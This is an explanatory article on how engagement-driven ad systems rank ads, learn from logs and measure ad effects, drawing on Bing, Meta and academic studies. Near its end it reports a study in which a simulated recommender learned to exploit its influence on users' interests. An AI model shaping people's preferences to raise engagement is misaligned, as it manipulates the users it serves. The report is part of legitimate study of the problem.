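# Targeted advertising that maximises engagement without a causal model of its users

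## How does an advertising system choose which ad a person sees?

Targeted advertising means choosing which ad a person sees from data about that person and the situation, such as the words they just searched for, the videos they watched last week, their location and the time of day. It pays for most of the large search engines and social networks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported $59.4 billion of advertising revenue out of $60.8 billion in total in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), and 3.6 billion people using at least one of its apps each day. Software chooses each ad in a fraction of a second, and it learns how to choose from records of what earlier users did when they were shown ads.

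Critics say that advertising systems learn which ads come before clicks and purchases without representing why people click or how an ad affects the person who sees it. How far this is true depends on the details of how each system works.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the ad system behind Microsoft's search engine Bing as involving three parties. Advertisers write ads and bid to show them. Publishers, such as search engines, offer a service that people want and sell ad space beside it. Users reveal their interests and sometimes click on ads. A large publisher runs the placement software itself and designs it to further its own interests, which include keeping users and advertisers satisfied enough to come back.

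### One ad request, step by step

When a person scrolling through Instagram reaches the point where the next ad belongs, their phone sends a request, and the advertising system has to return an ad before they notice a gap.

Before the system chooses an ad, advertisers set an optimisation goal (the result they want from delivery), a budget and a billing event (what they pay for, such as a display or a click), according to Meta's developer documentation page *Bidding*. They also choose an audience. On Instagram, they can select people by age, location and interests, or start from a list of customers' e-mail addresses and build a "lookalike audience" of people who resemble those customers.

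The system first narrows the pool of ads it could show. Andromeda, Meta's retrieval model, selects several thousand ads from a pool of tens of millions, as AdExchanger reported in 2025. No model could examine tens of millions of ads closely in the time available, so this step has to use little computation per ad, which makes the selection rough.

A more precise model then estimates, for each remaining ad, the chance that this man will do what the advertiser wants. If the advertiser wants clicks, the model predicts a click-through rate, the share of displays that end in a click. If the advertiser wants a purchase, a sign-up or an app installation, the industry calls that action a conversion, and the model predicts a conversion rate. Instagram calls the chance of the advertiser's chosen action the "estimated action rate", and its models may use data on what the man does both on and off Meta's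 services.

Then the system multiplies. In the notation of Bottou and colleagues, an ad with bid *b* per click and estimated click chance *q* gets the rank-score

*r* = *b* × *q*.

Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and the model estimates a 3% chance that the person will click its ad. The ad's score is $2 × 3%, or 6 cents. A second advertiser bids $5, but its ad has only a 1% estimated chance of a click, so it scores 5 cents and the first ad wins despite the lower bid. The score is the revenue the publisher could expect from showing the ad once if the advertiser paid its full bid. A search page has room for several ads, so the search engine picks the arrangement with the highest total score and leaves a position empty if no ad reaches the minimum score for it.

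Under the second-price rule that search engines adopted, the winner pays for each click the smallest bid that would still have won, so it could not have got the same place for less by bidding lower. In the example, that price is about $1.67, because $1.67 multiplied by a 3% chance of a click is about 5 cents, which matches the rival's figure.

Bottou and colleagues list several weaknesses of a score built only from bids and click probabilities. An advertiser can push an irrelevant ad to the top for a while by raising its bid. A deceptive ad can attract many clicks and send those users to a spam site. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads altogether or leave for a competing site, which hurts the publisher more than any one advertiser. Search engines therefore added terms for relevance and user satisfaction to the score, with further statistical models to estimate them.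 Instagram likewise ranks ads by a "total value score" that combines the bid, the estimated action rate and a measure of ad quality. The quality measure is based on feedback from people who view or hide the ad, and on signs of poor quality such as sensationalised language. If frequent hiding took 2 cents off the score of the $2 ad in the example, its score would drop to 4 cents and the $5 ad would win. This gives users some protection, though mainly against annoyances that show up in the data.

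The winning ad appears, and the man clicks it or scrolls past. The system records what it showed, to whom, in what situation, and what followed in a training log, on which the next version of the model is trained. For each row of the log, training compares the model's estimate with the outcome and adjusts the model to reduce a penalty. The standard penalty for an estimate *p* is −ln *p* if the man clicks and −ln(1 − *p*) if he does not. An estimate of 3% gives a penalty of about 3.5 if he clicks and about 0.03 if he does not. Averaged over many rows, the penalty is lowest when the estimates match the frequencies in the log, so that about 3 in every 100 displays rated at 3% end in a click. Meta judges its ad models by normalised entropy, a rescaled form of the same penalty.

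The log records only the ad this man saw, not the several thousand others he might have seen. The existing model largely determined which ad that was. Bottou and colleagues point out that placement decisions in this way change the data that later models learn from.

### The basic concepts

Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits, that a company uses to measure success. If a car ad plays to the end on a woman's phone, that counts as engagement whether she admired the car or had put the phone down to make tea.

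A reward is the number that a system is trained to maximise. For a shoe shop's campaign, it might be 1 for every purchase and 0 for everything else. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an ad, given the information it has about the user. Examples are "show the eligible ad with the highest bid times click chance" and "show everyone the shoe ad".

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one seem to cause the other. For example, someone who has decided to buy running shoes searches for them, which brings up shoe ads, and then buys a pair. The ad and the purchase both appear in the log, but the earlier decision may have caused both. Bottou and colleagues suspected that the user's intention was a confounder of this kind in Bing's click data.

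A randomised experiment deals with confounders, including those nobody has thought of, by deciding at random who sees the ad. The platform could toss a coin for each of a million users and show the shoe ad only to those who got heads. People who had already decided to buy shoes would be about equally common in both groups, so any sizeable difference in purchases must come from the ad. But at Bing, each experiment typically took a couple of months, and engineers first had to build the proposed change in full. Users are easy to split at random, but several advertisers compete in every auction, and Bottou and colleagues thought it probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

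A causal model represents what causes what, and predicts both the result of an action and how that result comes about. For the shoe ad, the model could be drawn as three arrows. The first runs from the decision to buy shoes to the purchase, the second from that decision to the search and so to the ad, and the third from the ad to the purchase. The advertiser would like to know the strength of the third arrow, because it could then estimate how many sales it would lose by withdrawing the ad. The auction can run without a causal model. It needs only an estimated chance of engagement for each combination of user, ad and situation, which the system can calculate from the log.

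### What these systems are in 2026

The predictors have become very large. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on a call in October 2025 that one way to think of the company was as "three giant transformers", which run Facebook, Instagram and ad recommendations (Meta, 2025). A transformer is the type of neural network behind chatbots. The central model for advertising is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM.

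GEM learns from the content of ads and from people's behaviour towards both ads and ordinary posts. Meta divided the inputs into two groups when it introduced the model. Some are attributes, such as a user's age and location or an ad's format. The others are sequences of a person's clicks, views and other interactions, in order and up to thousands of events long. In a later post on how it trains GEM, Meta said that the model has trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and that it predicts click-through and conversion rates. These predictions are the same kind of quantity as the *q* in the worked example.

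Meta uses GEM mainly to train the hundreds of smaller models that serve users. One technique is distillation, in which a small model trains on GEM's predictions. Meta also keeps updating GEM on new data as it arrives, which companies don't usually do with language models.

An ad system has only milliseconds to respond, too little time to process a long user history. Meta therefore uses one model to process each user's history ahead of time and store a compact numerical summary. When a request comes in, a lighter model combines that summary with fresh information about the user and the candidate ads. How much a past action counts depends on the ad being scored, so a click on a marathon video might count for much more when the ad is for running shoes than when it is for cookware. Meta's engineers found that histories with a mix of views, clicks and conversions gave better predictions than histories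 of one kind of action. They also found that each doubling of computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign yet of levelling off.

In the last quarter of 2025, Meta launched the Adaptive Ranking Model on Instagram. The model has on the order of a trillion parameters, but it runs at the time of each ad request and returns results in about a tenth of a second. Meta achieved this partly by cutting repeated computation. Older models processed every pairing of user and ad separately, while the new one processes the user's history once per request and reuses the result for all the candidate ads.

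Meta has given figures for most of these changes. The trade news site PPC Land has followed them from quarter to quarter, and the newest are in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026).

| Period | Change | Ad clicks | Conversions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Launch of GEM | | +5% on Instagram, +3% on Facebook Feed | Meta |
| Q4 2025 | New sequence-learning design for GEM, more training hardware | +3.5% on Facebook | | PPC Land |
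| From Q4 2025 | Adaptive Ranking Model on Instagram | +5% click-through rate for targeted users | +3% for targeted users | Meta |
| Q1 2026 | Adaptive Ranking Model extended to conversions outside Meta's apps | | +1.6% conversion rate | PPC Land |
| Q2 2026 | GEM together with new user-understanding models | +8.3% on Facebook | +15.7% on Facebook | Meta |
| October 2026 | GEM across Meta's apps | +12% click-through rate | +18.9% | Rijo |

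These percentages cannot be added together because they refer to different apps, groups of users and starting points. They are also hard to attribute to a single model. AdExchanger attributed the mid-2025 gains of 5% and 3% to improvements in Andromeda, the retrieval model, while Meta's engineers attributed them to GEM. Still, it is clear enough that more history and more computation have kept producing more clicks and more recorded conversions. Meta itself credits the added computation for better ad results, according to *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026).

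Advertising systems have also begun to use language models. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta introduced its Generative Recommender, which predicts the best ad by considering the content of ads and a user's preferences together. Earlier systems scored every candidate separately. Meta has put a first version into the retrieval step. Zuckerberg told investors on the July call that language models add an understanding of what content is about and "why it is compelling". He was speaking of ordinary posts, but the remark is relevant to the critics' charge that these systems lack a causal model, because a system that represented why people respond would be closer to having one. For ads, Meta has described a better-informed prediction of which one suits a person, and such a prediction can improve a great deal without any estimate of the ad's effect on that person.

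### Where reinforcement learning comes in

Most ad ranking uses supervised learning, in which a model learns to make predictions from logs. Each row of the log records whether the person clicked, which gives the model the right answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy for choosing actions, using the rewards that follow them, often over many steps. The reward shows how well an action worked, but not which action would have been best, so the system needs some exploration. In advertising, this means showing some ads partly at random to learn how people respond. PPC Land places reinforcement learning above the click and conversion models, where it uses their output to choose actions.

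In automatic bidding, the platform sets bids on an advertiser's behalf. A shop might give it $1,000 for the day and set a maximum price per click. If the platform bids too high in the morning, it will have no money left for the evening, but if it bids too low, some of the budget will go unspent. In a formulation that researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba published in 2024, the bidding policy takes five inputs at each step: the time left, the budget left, the speed of spending, and the current and average cost-efficiency. It then adjusts the multipliers that convert the separately predicted value of each ad display into a bid, and its reward is the value the campaign gains in that period. The researchers considered it unsafe to let the policy learn by trial and error in the live market, so they trained it on past logs as well.

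PPC Land also counts Meta's ranking gains from GEM as a use of reinforcement learning. Meta's engineering posts support a narrower reading, since the tasks they list for GEM are predicting clicks and conversions. An automatic bidder plans ahead how to spend an advertiser's budget. Reinforcement learning can also plan the series of ads that one person sees over days or weeks, and the reward then depends on how that person behaves later.

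## Why is predicting a click different from knowing what an ad does?

People who searched for marathon training plans last week click on running-shoe ads more often than other people do. A platform can learn this association from its log. It might also learn that showing the shoe ad to a certain woman raises her chance of buying shoes this week from 2% to 2.5%. That increase of half a percentage point is the ad's effect. In principle, the platform might also learn how the ad worked. The ad may have told her about a shop she had never heard of, or she may have resolved to spend less and given in after the fifth reminder.

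The criticism that ad systems lack a causal model can mean that they lack estimates of an ad's effects, or that they lack an account of the path by which the ad produces them. An association is enough to forecast next week's clicks, as long as the platform keeps choosing ads the same way. Changing how the platform chooses, or deciding whether an ad is worth showing at all, requires an estimate of what the woman would have done without the ad, which the log doesn't record. The path is even harder to establish, because the ad for the unknown shop and the fifth reminder could add exactly the same half point. The path matters when conditions change, since an ad can introduce her to a shop only once, and it also matters for judging whether the ad did her any good.

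### The second ad on a Bing page

Bing's click model estimated each ad's chance of a click without regard to the other ads on the page. Bottou and colleagues wondered whether the estimate for the second ad should also depend on how strong the ad above it was. They drew two sets of 2,000 result pages from three hours of logs. The model had given the top ad less than a 15% chance of a click on the pages in one set, and 15% or more on those in the other. The table shows how often people clicked the second ad.

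| Estimated click chance of the top ad | All pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% (1,823 pages) | 18.1% (176 pages) |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% (1,500 pages) | 15.6% (500 pages) |

Across all pages, the second ad gets a click more often below a strong top ad (7.5%) than below a weaker one (6.2%). But when the pages are split into two groups by the second ad's own estimated click rate, it gets a click less often below a strong top ad in both groups. The overall result reverses because strong second ads get many more clicks whatever ad is above them, and they appeared on a quarter of the pages with a strong top ad but only about 9% of the others.

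Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Bottou and colleagues compare it to a well-known medical example. A less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded more often than open surgery overall (83% to 78%), but surgery did better for both small and large stones. Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat.

On the Bing pages, the likely confounder was the user's intention. Someone who types "car insurance" is often ready to shop, and so more inclined to click any ad on the page. The query also raises the model's estimate for the top ad. High estimates for the top ad therefore coincide with clicks on the second ad, even if the top ad does nothing to help the second. The second ad's own estimate also depends on the query, so splitting the pages by that estimate removes much of the influence of the user's intention. The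 comparison after the split suggests that a strong top ad takes clicks away from the ad below, though another unrecorded cause could reverse the result again.

Adding the top ad's strength to the model would probably have made its predictions more accurate, but Bottou and colleagues expected the change to lose clicks and money. It would have lowered the estimates for second ads on commercial pages, so more of them would have missed the minimum score and dropped to the side of the page, where fewer people notice them. The minimum scores could be adjusted to compensate, but the table didn't show what the result would be.

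To reason about such changes, Bing's engineers built a causal model of the whole ad system, using eight equations that each gave one quantity as a function of its direct causes. They knew six of the functions because they had designed those parts: how the system finds eligible ads, scores them, arranges them and sets prices. They did not know the other two, which described how a person's intention turns into a search and how that person responds to the ads on the page.

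### Learning from random choices

Choosing ads at random lets a platform estimate an ad's effect without filling in that blank. Suppose a shoe shop has two ads, A and B, and a platform has 10,000 users. Their browsing suggests that half are keen runners and half are casual ones. The platform shows each keen runner ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1, and reverses these probabilities for casual runners. Keen runners click A 6% of the time and B 8%, while casual runners click A 1% of the time and B 2%.

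| Users | Ad | Displays | Clicks | Probability of this ad | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | A | 4,500 | 270 | 0.9 | 300 |
| Keen | B | 500 | 40 | 0.1 | 400 |
| Casual | A | 500 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Casual | B | 4,500 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 |

Ad B works better than ad A for everyone, but A has the higher click rate in the raw log because it was shown to keen people. A got 275 clicks from 5,000 displays (5.5%), while B got 130 from 5,000 (2.6%).

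Reweighting corrects this by dividing each click by the probability that the policy would choose that ad for that user. A keen user's click on B counts as ten clicks, because the policy showed B to only one keen user in ten. The corrected totals are 350 clicks for A and 500 for B. Dividing these by all 10,000 users gives the click rates the shop could expect, which are 3.5% if every user saw A and 5.0% if every user saw B.

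The same idea works for any new policy. If *y* is the outcome on a row of the log (1 for a click, 0 for none), *a* the ad shown and *x* what the system had recorded about the user, then the expected click rate under the new policy is approximately the average over all rows of

*y* × *P*\*(*a* | *x*) / *P*(*a* | *x*),

where *P* is the probability with which the old policy chose that ad and *P*\* the probability with which the new one would. Nobody needs to know why keen people click. The platform does need to have logged the probabilities, and the choice must really have been random once *x* was given. If the policy had never shown B to a keen user, no weighting could recover the missing 8%.

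Rare choices also make the estimate unreliable. Most of B's corrected total comes from 40 clicks, each counted ten times, so luck could easily shift the 5.0% by half a percentage point. Bottou and colleagues deal with this by discarding the rows with the most extreme weights and reporting the uncertainty in two parts. The first comes from having too few rows and shrinks with more data. The second comes from exploring too little, and reducing it requires changing the experiment.

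They tried the method on Bing. For each page, the ad engine multiplied the minimum scores for the prominent positions by a random number, which averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From 22 million pages, collected over five weeks, they estimated how higher or lower minimums would have changed the number of prominent ads, the clicks and the revenue. As a check, they cut the minimums by about 18% on a separate set of pages, and the measurements matched the estimates closely. Compared with using no randomisation, randomising the minimums slightly raised the number of prominent ads and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

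The estimates do not account for how users and advertisers would react to the change. Bing randomised each page separately, so if a person gradually learned to ignore more crowded pages, the estimates would hardly reflect it.

### Contextual bandits

A system that continually makes such random choices and learns from them is solving a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to spend money on all of them to find out which pays best. In each round, the system sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward for that action alone.

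In the notation of Bottou and colleagues, the action is *a* = π(*x*, ε) and the reward is *y* = *r*(*x*, *a*, ε′). Here *x* is the context, π is the policy, *r* is the world's unknown response, and the two ε terms stand for chance. The system has to balance exploring other ads against showing the one that has done best so far. This setup assumes that earlier choices do not affect the context in each new round. If they do, for instance because yesterday's ads changed what the user wants today, the problem becomes one of full reinforcement learning.

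A contextual bandit that explores properly learns how ads affect clicks. It can establish by experiment that ad B earns more clicks than ad A from keen users, which is about as good as causal evidence gets. The system therefore has some causal knowledge, but it has no model of why people respond.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, observed that few firms could run a system that manages exploration as it learns. More often, a firm trains a model on past data and then deploys the finished model.

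Nobody can click an ad that isn't shown, so the effect of showing an ad on the number of clicks it gets is its click rate. But people also buy things without seeing an ad. A bandit that is rewarded for every purchase after an ad, and that must always show an ad, can learn which ad is followed by the most purchases, but not how many of those people would have bought anyway, because showing nothing was never one of its options.

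### Do ads cause the sales credited to them?

The incremental effect of an ad is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose Ana buys from a certain shop regularly, and its ad raises her chance of buying this week from 10% to 10.5%. Ben hardly knows the shop, and the ad raises his chance from 1% to 3%.

A model predicts that Ana has a 10.5% chance of buying after seeing a shop's ad and Ben has a 3% chance, so the shop shows the ad to Ana. If the shop shows the ad to 1,000 people like Ana, 105 will buy, but 100 of them would have bought without it. If it shows the ad to 1,000 people like Ben, only 30 will buy, but 20 of them will do so because of the ad. The shop would therefore get four times as many extra sales by advertising to people like Ben, whom the model ranks lower.

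The advertising industry's usual ways of counting sales do not separate sales the ad caused from sales that would have happened anyway. Under last-click attribution, a sale counts for an ad if the buyer clicked it within a set period, such as seven days, and it was the latest ad they had seen. This rule credits the ad with sales to buyers like Ana and misses people who saw the ad but bought after that period.

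Search ads for a company's own name are an obvious place to look for sales that the ads did not cause. Someone who searches for "eBay" may click an eBay ad just above the ordinary link to the site. In 2015 the economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis reported experiments in which eBay suspended its paid search ads, and most of the traffic reached its site anyway. To measure the effect on sales, they randomised across 210 media markets instead of individual users and compared how sales changed with and without the ads. They also showed that estimates made without an experiment could lead a company to spend far too much or too little on search ads.

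eBay is not a typical advertiser, however. Goette, Coviello and Gneezy, in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, ran a similar experiment with the car-shopping site Edmunds.com, which they considered more representative, and got starkly different results. A household name may simply have more visitors who will find their way to it regardless.

Facebook offers a broader test by letting advertisers run randomised trials of their campaigns. It splits the advertiser's audience at random into a test group and a control group. When the advertiser's ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook withholds it and shows the runner-up, which is the ad that person would have seen if the campaign had never run. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) studied 15 such trials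 from 2015, with 1.6 billion ad displays in total. They asked whether an analyst could have reached the same results without the control group, by comparing people in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not.

In one trial, a retailer ran a two-week campaign aimed at 25.5 million users, 70% of whom were in the test group. In that group 0.045% bought online, compared with 0.033% in the control group. The published rates are all multiplied by the same secret number, which doesn't change their ratios. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so the difference of 0.012 percentage points must have come from them, and among them it was about 0.033 points. They bought at a rate of 0.079%, compared with about 0.046% if they hadn't seen the ad. The ad therefore raised their purchases by 73%, a figure the industry calls lift.

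Comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not would have put the lift at 316%. But the two groups differed from the start. Those who saw the ad were older, more often women and more than twice as often married, and they used Facebook more on their phones. Facebook's delivery system also favours people it predicts will buy. When Gordon and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, the estimate fell to 222%. With the fullest data, some of their methods came close to the true figure.

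The estimates were much less accurate in other trials. In one, the ad's measured lift was 2.4%, but the best estimate made without the control group was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group had seen that ad, so the delivery system could be very selective in picking likely buyers. In another trial, most of the methods underestimated the lift. Across the campaigns that measured purchases, half of the estimates from each method Gordon and colleagues used were off by more than a factor of three.

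The 15 trials may have been too few, or the data too thin. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 trials, using deep-learning models to process over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely each person was to take the action the advertiser wanted. One method grouped users by their estimated chance of seeing the ad, then compared those who saw it with those who didn't within each group. The other, double machine learning, predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy, then measures the relationship between the parts of exposure and buying that those predictions leave unexplained. The table gives the median lift for outcomes at three stages on the way to a purchase.

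| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Comparing users with a similar chance of seeing the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better of the two methods still made the typical ad look almost five times as effective as it was. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Whether a person sees an ad depends on who else was bidding at that moment and on what the platform had just estimated about the person, and platforms usually don't keep those details for every auction. The trials came from advertisers who had chosen to experiment, so the medians may not hold for other advertisers. The failure of the adjustments is harder to dismiss, because few analysts will ever have better data.

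### Predicting the effect of a whole campaign

Even if trials are the only reliable measure of an ad's effect and most campaigns run without one, a platform can learn from the trials it has. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, treat each finished trial as one training example. They train a model to predict the effect measured in the trial from features of the campaign, such as its budget, industry, click-through rate and last-click conversions. The model then estimates effects for campaigns that had no control group.

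In the 2026 version of the paper, which uses 2,226 trials at Meta, the predictions account for 88% of the variation between campaigns in extra conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for last-click attribution. The gap is smaller on the question advertisers usually ask, which is whether a campaign was worth its money. The model gives a different answer from the trial in 8–12% of campaigns, and last-click attribution does so in 12–20%.

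The method makes use of confounding. Last-click conversions are a poor measure of an ad's effect because they include people who would have bought anyway. But if campaigns aimed at past customers regularly show many last-click sales and small effects in the trials, the model can learn that pattern and predict smaller effects for such campaigns. It learns an association between features and effects without learning how the effects come about, and that association weakens when conditions change. Accuracy falls from 88% to 72% for advertisers that were not in the training data. It drops by 21 percentage points when the model predicts for a year it was not trained on, and by 25 when it predicts for travel companies using trials from other industries.

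Amazon already uses a version of this model in its advertising business, and Meta has developed a similar approach for its Incremental Attribution product. One of the three authors works at Meta, and the other two now work at Amazon. By 2026, large platforms were estimating what ads cause. These models estimate the effect of a whole campaign, but they do not by themselves determine whether Ana or Ben sees the next ad.

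### When two ads reach different people

Advertisers also want to know which of two ads works better, and platforms offer A/B tests for this purpose. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain why these tests are still confounded even though the platform randomly assigns each member of the audience to ad A or ad B. The assignment only determines which ad a person is eligible to see. The delivery system then selects which of the eligible people see it, favouring those most likely to respond to that particular ad. The two ads therefore reach different kinds of people, which Braun and Schwartz call divergent delivery.

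In one example, a landscape gardener tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The system shows the water ad mostly to people who follow environmental causes and the garden ad mostly to people who like crafts and décor. If the water ad gets more responses, the gardener cannot tell whether its message was better or whether environmentalists would have responded to any of her ads.

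Braun and Schwartz encountered this problem in the summer of 2018 while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram. Twelve advertised city jobs, one for each combination of three careers, two headlines (serve your community, or advance your career) and two styles of text (more rational, or more emotional). The other two promoted local charities, for comparison. They targeted everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall on the American side of the border, and the ads reached 96,150 people, half of them women.

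The share of women in the audience was 52.2% for ads about work in the domestic violence unit, most of which pictured women, and 47.4% for ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. For the two charity ads, it was 57.0% for the one showing children in a classroom and 50.8% for the one showing children on a sports field with male coaches.

These differences are not large. Braun and Schwartz measure divergence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a person who saw one ad is of a given type, divided by the same odds for the other ad. A ratio of 1 means that both ads' audiences had the same proportion of that type. For women, the ratio between the domestic violence and patrol ads is about 1.2. In the shoe shop example, nine in ten people who saw A were keen, compared with one in ten who saw B, so the ratio is 81.

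But gender was visible in Detroit only because Facebook reported results by gender. The delivery system relies much more on interests and behaviour that the advertiser never sees, and the audiences may have differed far more in those. The advertiser cannot correct the comparison by reweighting either, because that requires the probability with which the system chose each ad for each person, which the platform does not disclose. In an ordinary test report, the shoe shop would see 5.5% against 2.6% and drop the better ad.

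In the Detroit test, Facebook also withheld each ad from a group of people. Comparing against this group gives a sound estimate of the ad's effect on the people chosen to see it. It doesn't help compare the two ads with each other, because Facebook chose different people for each. A platform could force both ads to reach the same mix of people, but it would then have to skip some of those most likely to respond, and Braun and Schwartz doubt that any platform would give up the revenue.

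How much it matters to separate an ad's effect from the effect of its delivery depends on how the results will be used. An advertiser that plans to run the winning ad on the same platform may be satisfied with a combined figure. But Detroit wanted to use what it learned on posters and at job fairs, where no algorithm would choose the readers.

### When a good prediction is good enough

None of this proves that companies should target by estimated effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost point out that the decision to show someone an ad can be right even when the estimate behind it is badly wrong. Suppose an offer is worth sending if it raises a customer's chance of buying by at least one percentage point. If the true effect on a customer is three points, the company will correctly send the offer whether it estimates the effect at two points or nine.

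Fernández-Loría and Provost compared two models on data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown ads to a randomly chosen 85% of a sample of nearly 14 million users. A causal tree estimated how much the ad raised each person's chance of converting. An ordinary decision tree, trained only on the 15% Criteo had not targeted, predicted who would convert without any ad. The researchers then ranked a fresh part of the sample by each model and targeted people from the top down. The ordinary tree brought in at least as many conversions as the causal tree at any given level of spending.

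An ad's effect is harder to measure than a purchase rate because it is a small difference between two small rates. About 10,000 people are enough to estimate a 1% purchase rate to within roughly a tenth of a percentage point. To distinguish a purchase rate of 1.1% from one of 1.0% by the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 160,000 people who see the ad and as many who don't, and it needs that many again for each type of customer it wants to tell apart. Noisy estimates of effect are part of the reason that ranking customers by predicted purchases can work better than ranking them by estimated effect, if the people most likely to buy are also those the ad influences most.

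Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, work out when that condition holds. In their model a person buys if the benefit they expect from buying is above zero, and the ad adds the same fixed push to everyone's expected benefit. The push changes the outcome only for people who were close to the line. With the size of push that they use as an illustration, the model gives these results:

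| Chance of buying without the ad | Chance with the ad | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 44% | 56% | 12.4 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

The effect grows with the chance of buying until that chance is a little under one half, and then it shrinks. People with the lowest chance are "lost causes", whom the ad cannot persuade, and people with the highest are "sure things", who would buy without it. In most marketing even the best prospects have a chance below 10%, so everyone is in the part of the table where a higher chance of buying goes with a larger effect. A company that targets the likeliest buyers therefore also targets the people its ads affect most, without estimating the effect.

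The rankings differ when some of the audience would buy anyway, such as people who search for a shop by name or have already filled a basket on its website. They also differ when the ad's push varies a lot from person to person. Neither Ana nor Ben is certain to buy without the ad, but in this model it pushes Ben about twenty times as hard as Ana, perhaps because it gives him new information and gives her none. Fernández-Loría and Loría show that the predictive ranking still works despite such differences if they are small compared with the differences in people's initial interest, or if the ad pushes hardest on the people who were most interested to begin with. Here, the ad pushes harder on Ben, who was less interested than Ana to begin with.

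The Criteo result is encouraging for predictive targeting, but it comes from only one data set, with 11 facts about each user, and two simple models. The ordinary tree also learned from people Criteo had randomly chosen not to show ads to, an advantage that a working ad system lacks. A platform's everyday log covers people whom an earlier model selected and who then saw the ad, so the purchases in it reflect both people's own intentions and the effects of past advertising.

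A ranking also doesn't show how far down the list a company should keep advertising. It can put the right people first without showing whether the ad earns back its cost on any of them, which eBay had to switch off its ads to find out. To learn that, a company has to measure the size of the ad's effect by withholding the ad from some people at random. Even then, it wouldn't know how the ad produced the effect. If Ben's two extra percentage points came from learning that the shop exists, and another man's two came from a countdown clock that hurried him, a system that targets by effect would rank them equally.

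## Does a click show what a person wants?

Ranking ads by the chance of a click serves users well only if people click on what they want. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives an example where they may not. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. It recommends the same three articles about student politics to both, and both click all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends are in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely to read an article about federal politics, but the platform has identical records for the two, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

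Suppose half the people with this record are like Alice and would click the federal article 20% of the time, while the other half are like Bob and would click it 2% of the time. A well-trained model will estimate 11% for all of them. That single figure minimises the training penalty, even though it is too low for Alice and too high for Bob.

More data would improve the platform's predictions. Once Bob has ignored a few articles on federal politics, his record will differ from Alice's and the platform will lower its estimate for him. It still won't represent the fact that he likes to see his friends. Kasirzadeh and Evans add the user's interests, which the record leaves out, to their causal diagram as a hidden variable. These interests influence what the user does next, and each recommendation can change them. A system in their simulation learned to exploit this effect of recommendations on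 interests.

### Other reasons for a click

Some clicks depend more on the layout of the page than on what the person wants. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) sets out the usual assumption that people click an item if they notice it and find it relevant. The chance of noticing the item in position *k* is roughly proportional to *k*^−β, where β measures how steeply attention falls. If β is 1, people notice the third item a third as often as the first. An ad that an earlier model put at the top therefore collects more clicks than an equally relevant ad below it, and a model trained on those clicks then rates it higher. The clicks also make past rankings look better matched to people's preferences than they were. For banners that show several job offers at once, *FairJob* (2024) recommends measuring performance only on displays with randomly chosen positions.

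Ads higher up also reduce clicks on those below, as the Bing data suggested. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025) uses the cascade model, in which a person reads the ads in order and leaves after the first click. If the top two ads have click chances of 10% and 20%, only 72% of readers reach the third. If 10% of those who reach it click, its click rate across all readers is 7.2%.

Position does carry some information, though. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) shows that a perfectly rational person would also read from the top and stop when looking further was no longer worth the effort. Where they stop is informative even if they click nothing. Reading this way makes most sense when people can trust the order, but the order of ads depends partly on who bid the most.

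People also click out of curiosity. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish news, defines clickbait as headlines and teasers that deliberately leave out information so that readers will click to find it. Such a click shows that the reader wanted the missing fact, but it is weak evidence that the article was worth opening. People also click ads designed to look like the surrounding articles because they mistake them for articles. The log records both kinds of click as successes. Training then raises the estimated click chance of such ads, and because the auction multiplies that chance by the bid, they win more often without their advertisers paying more.

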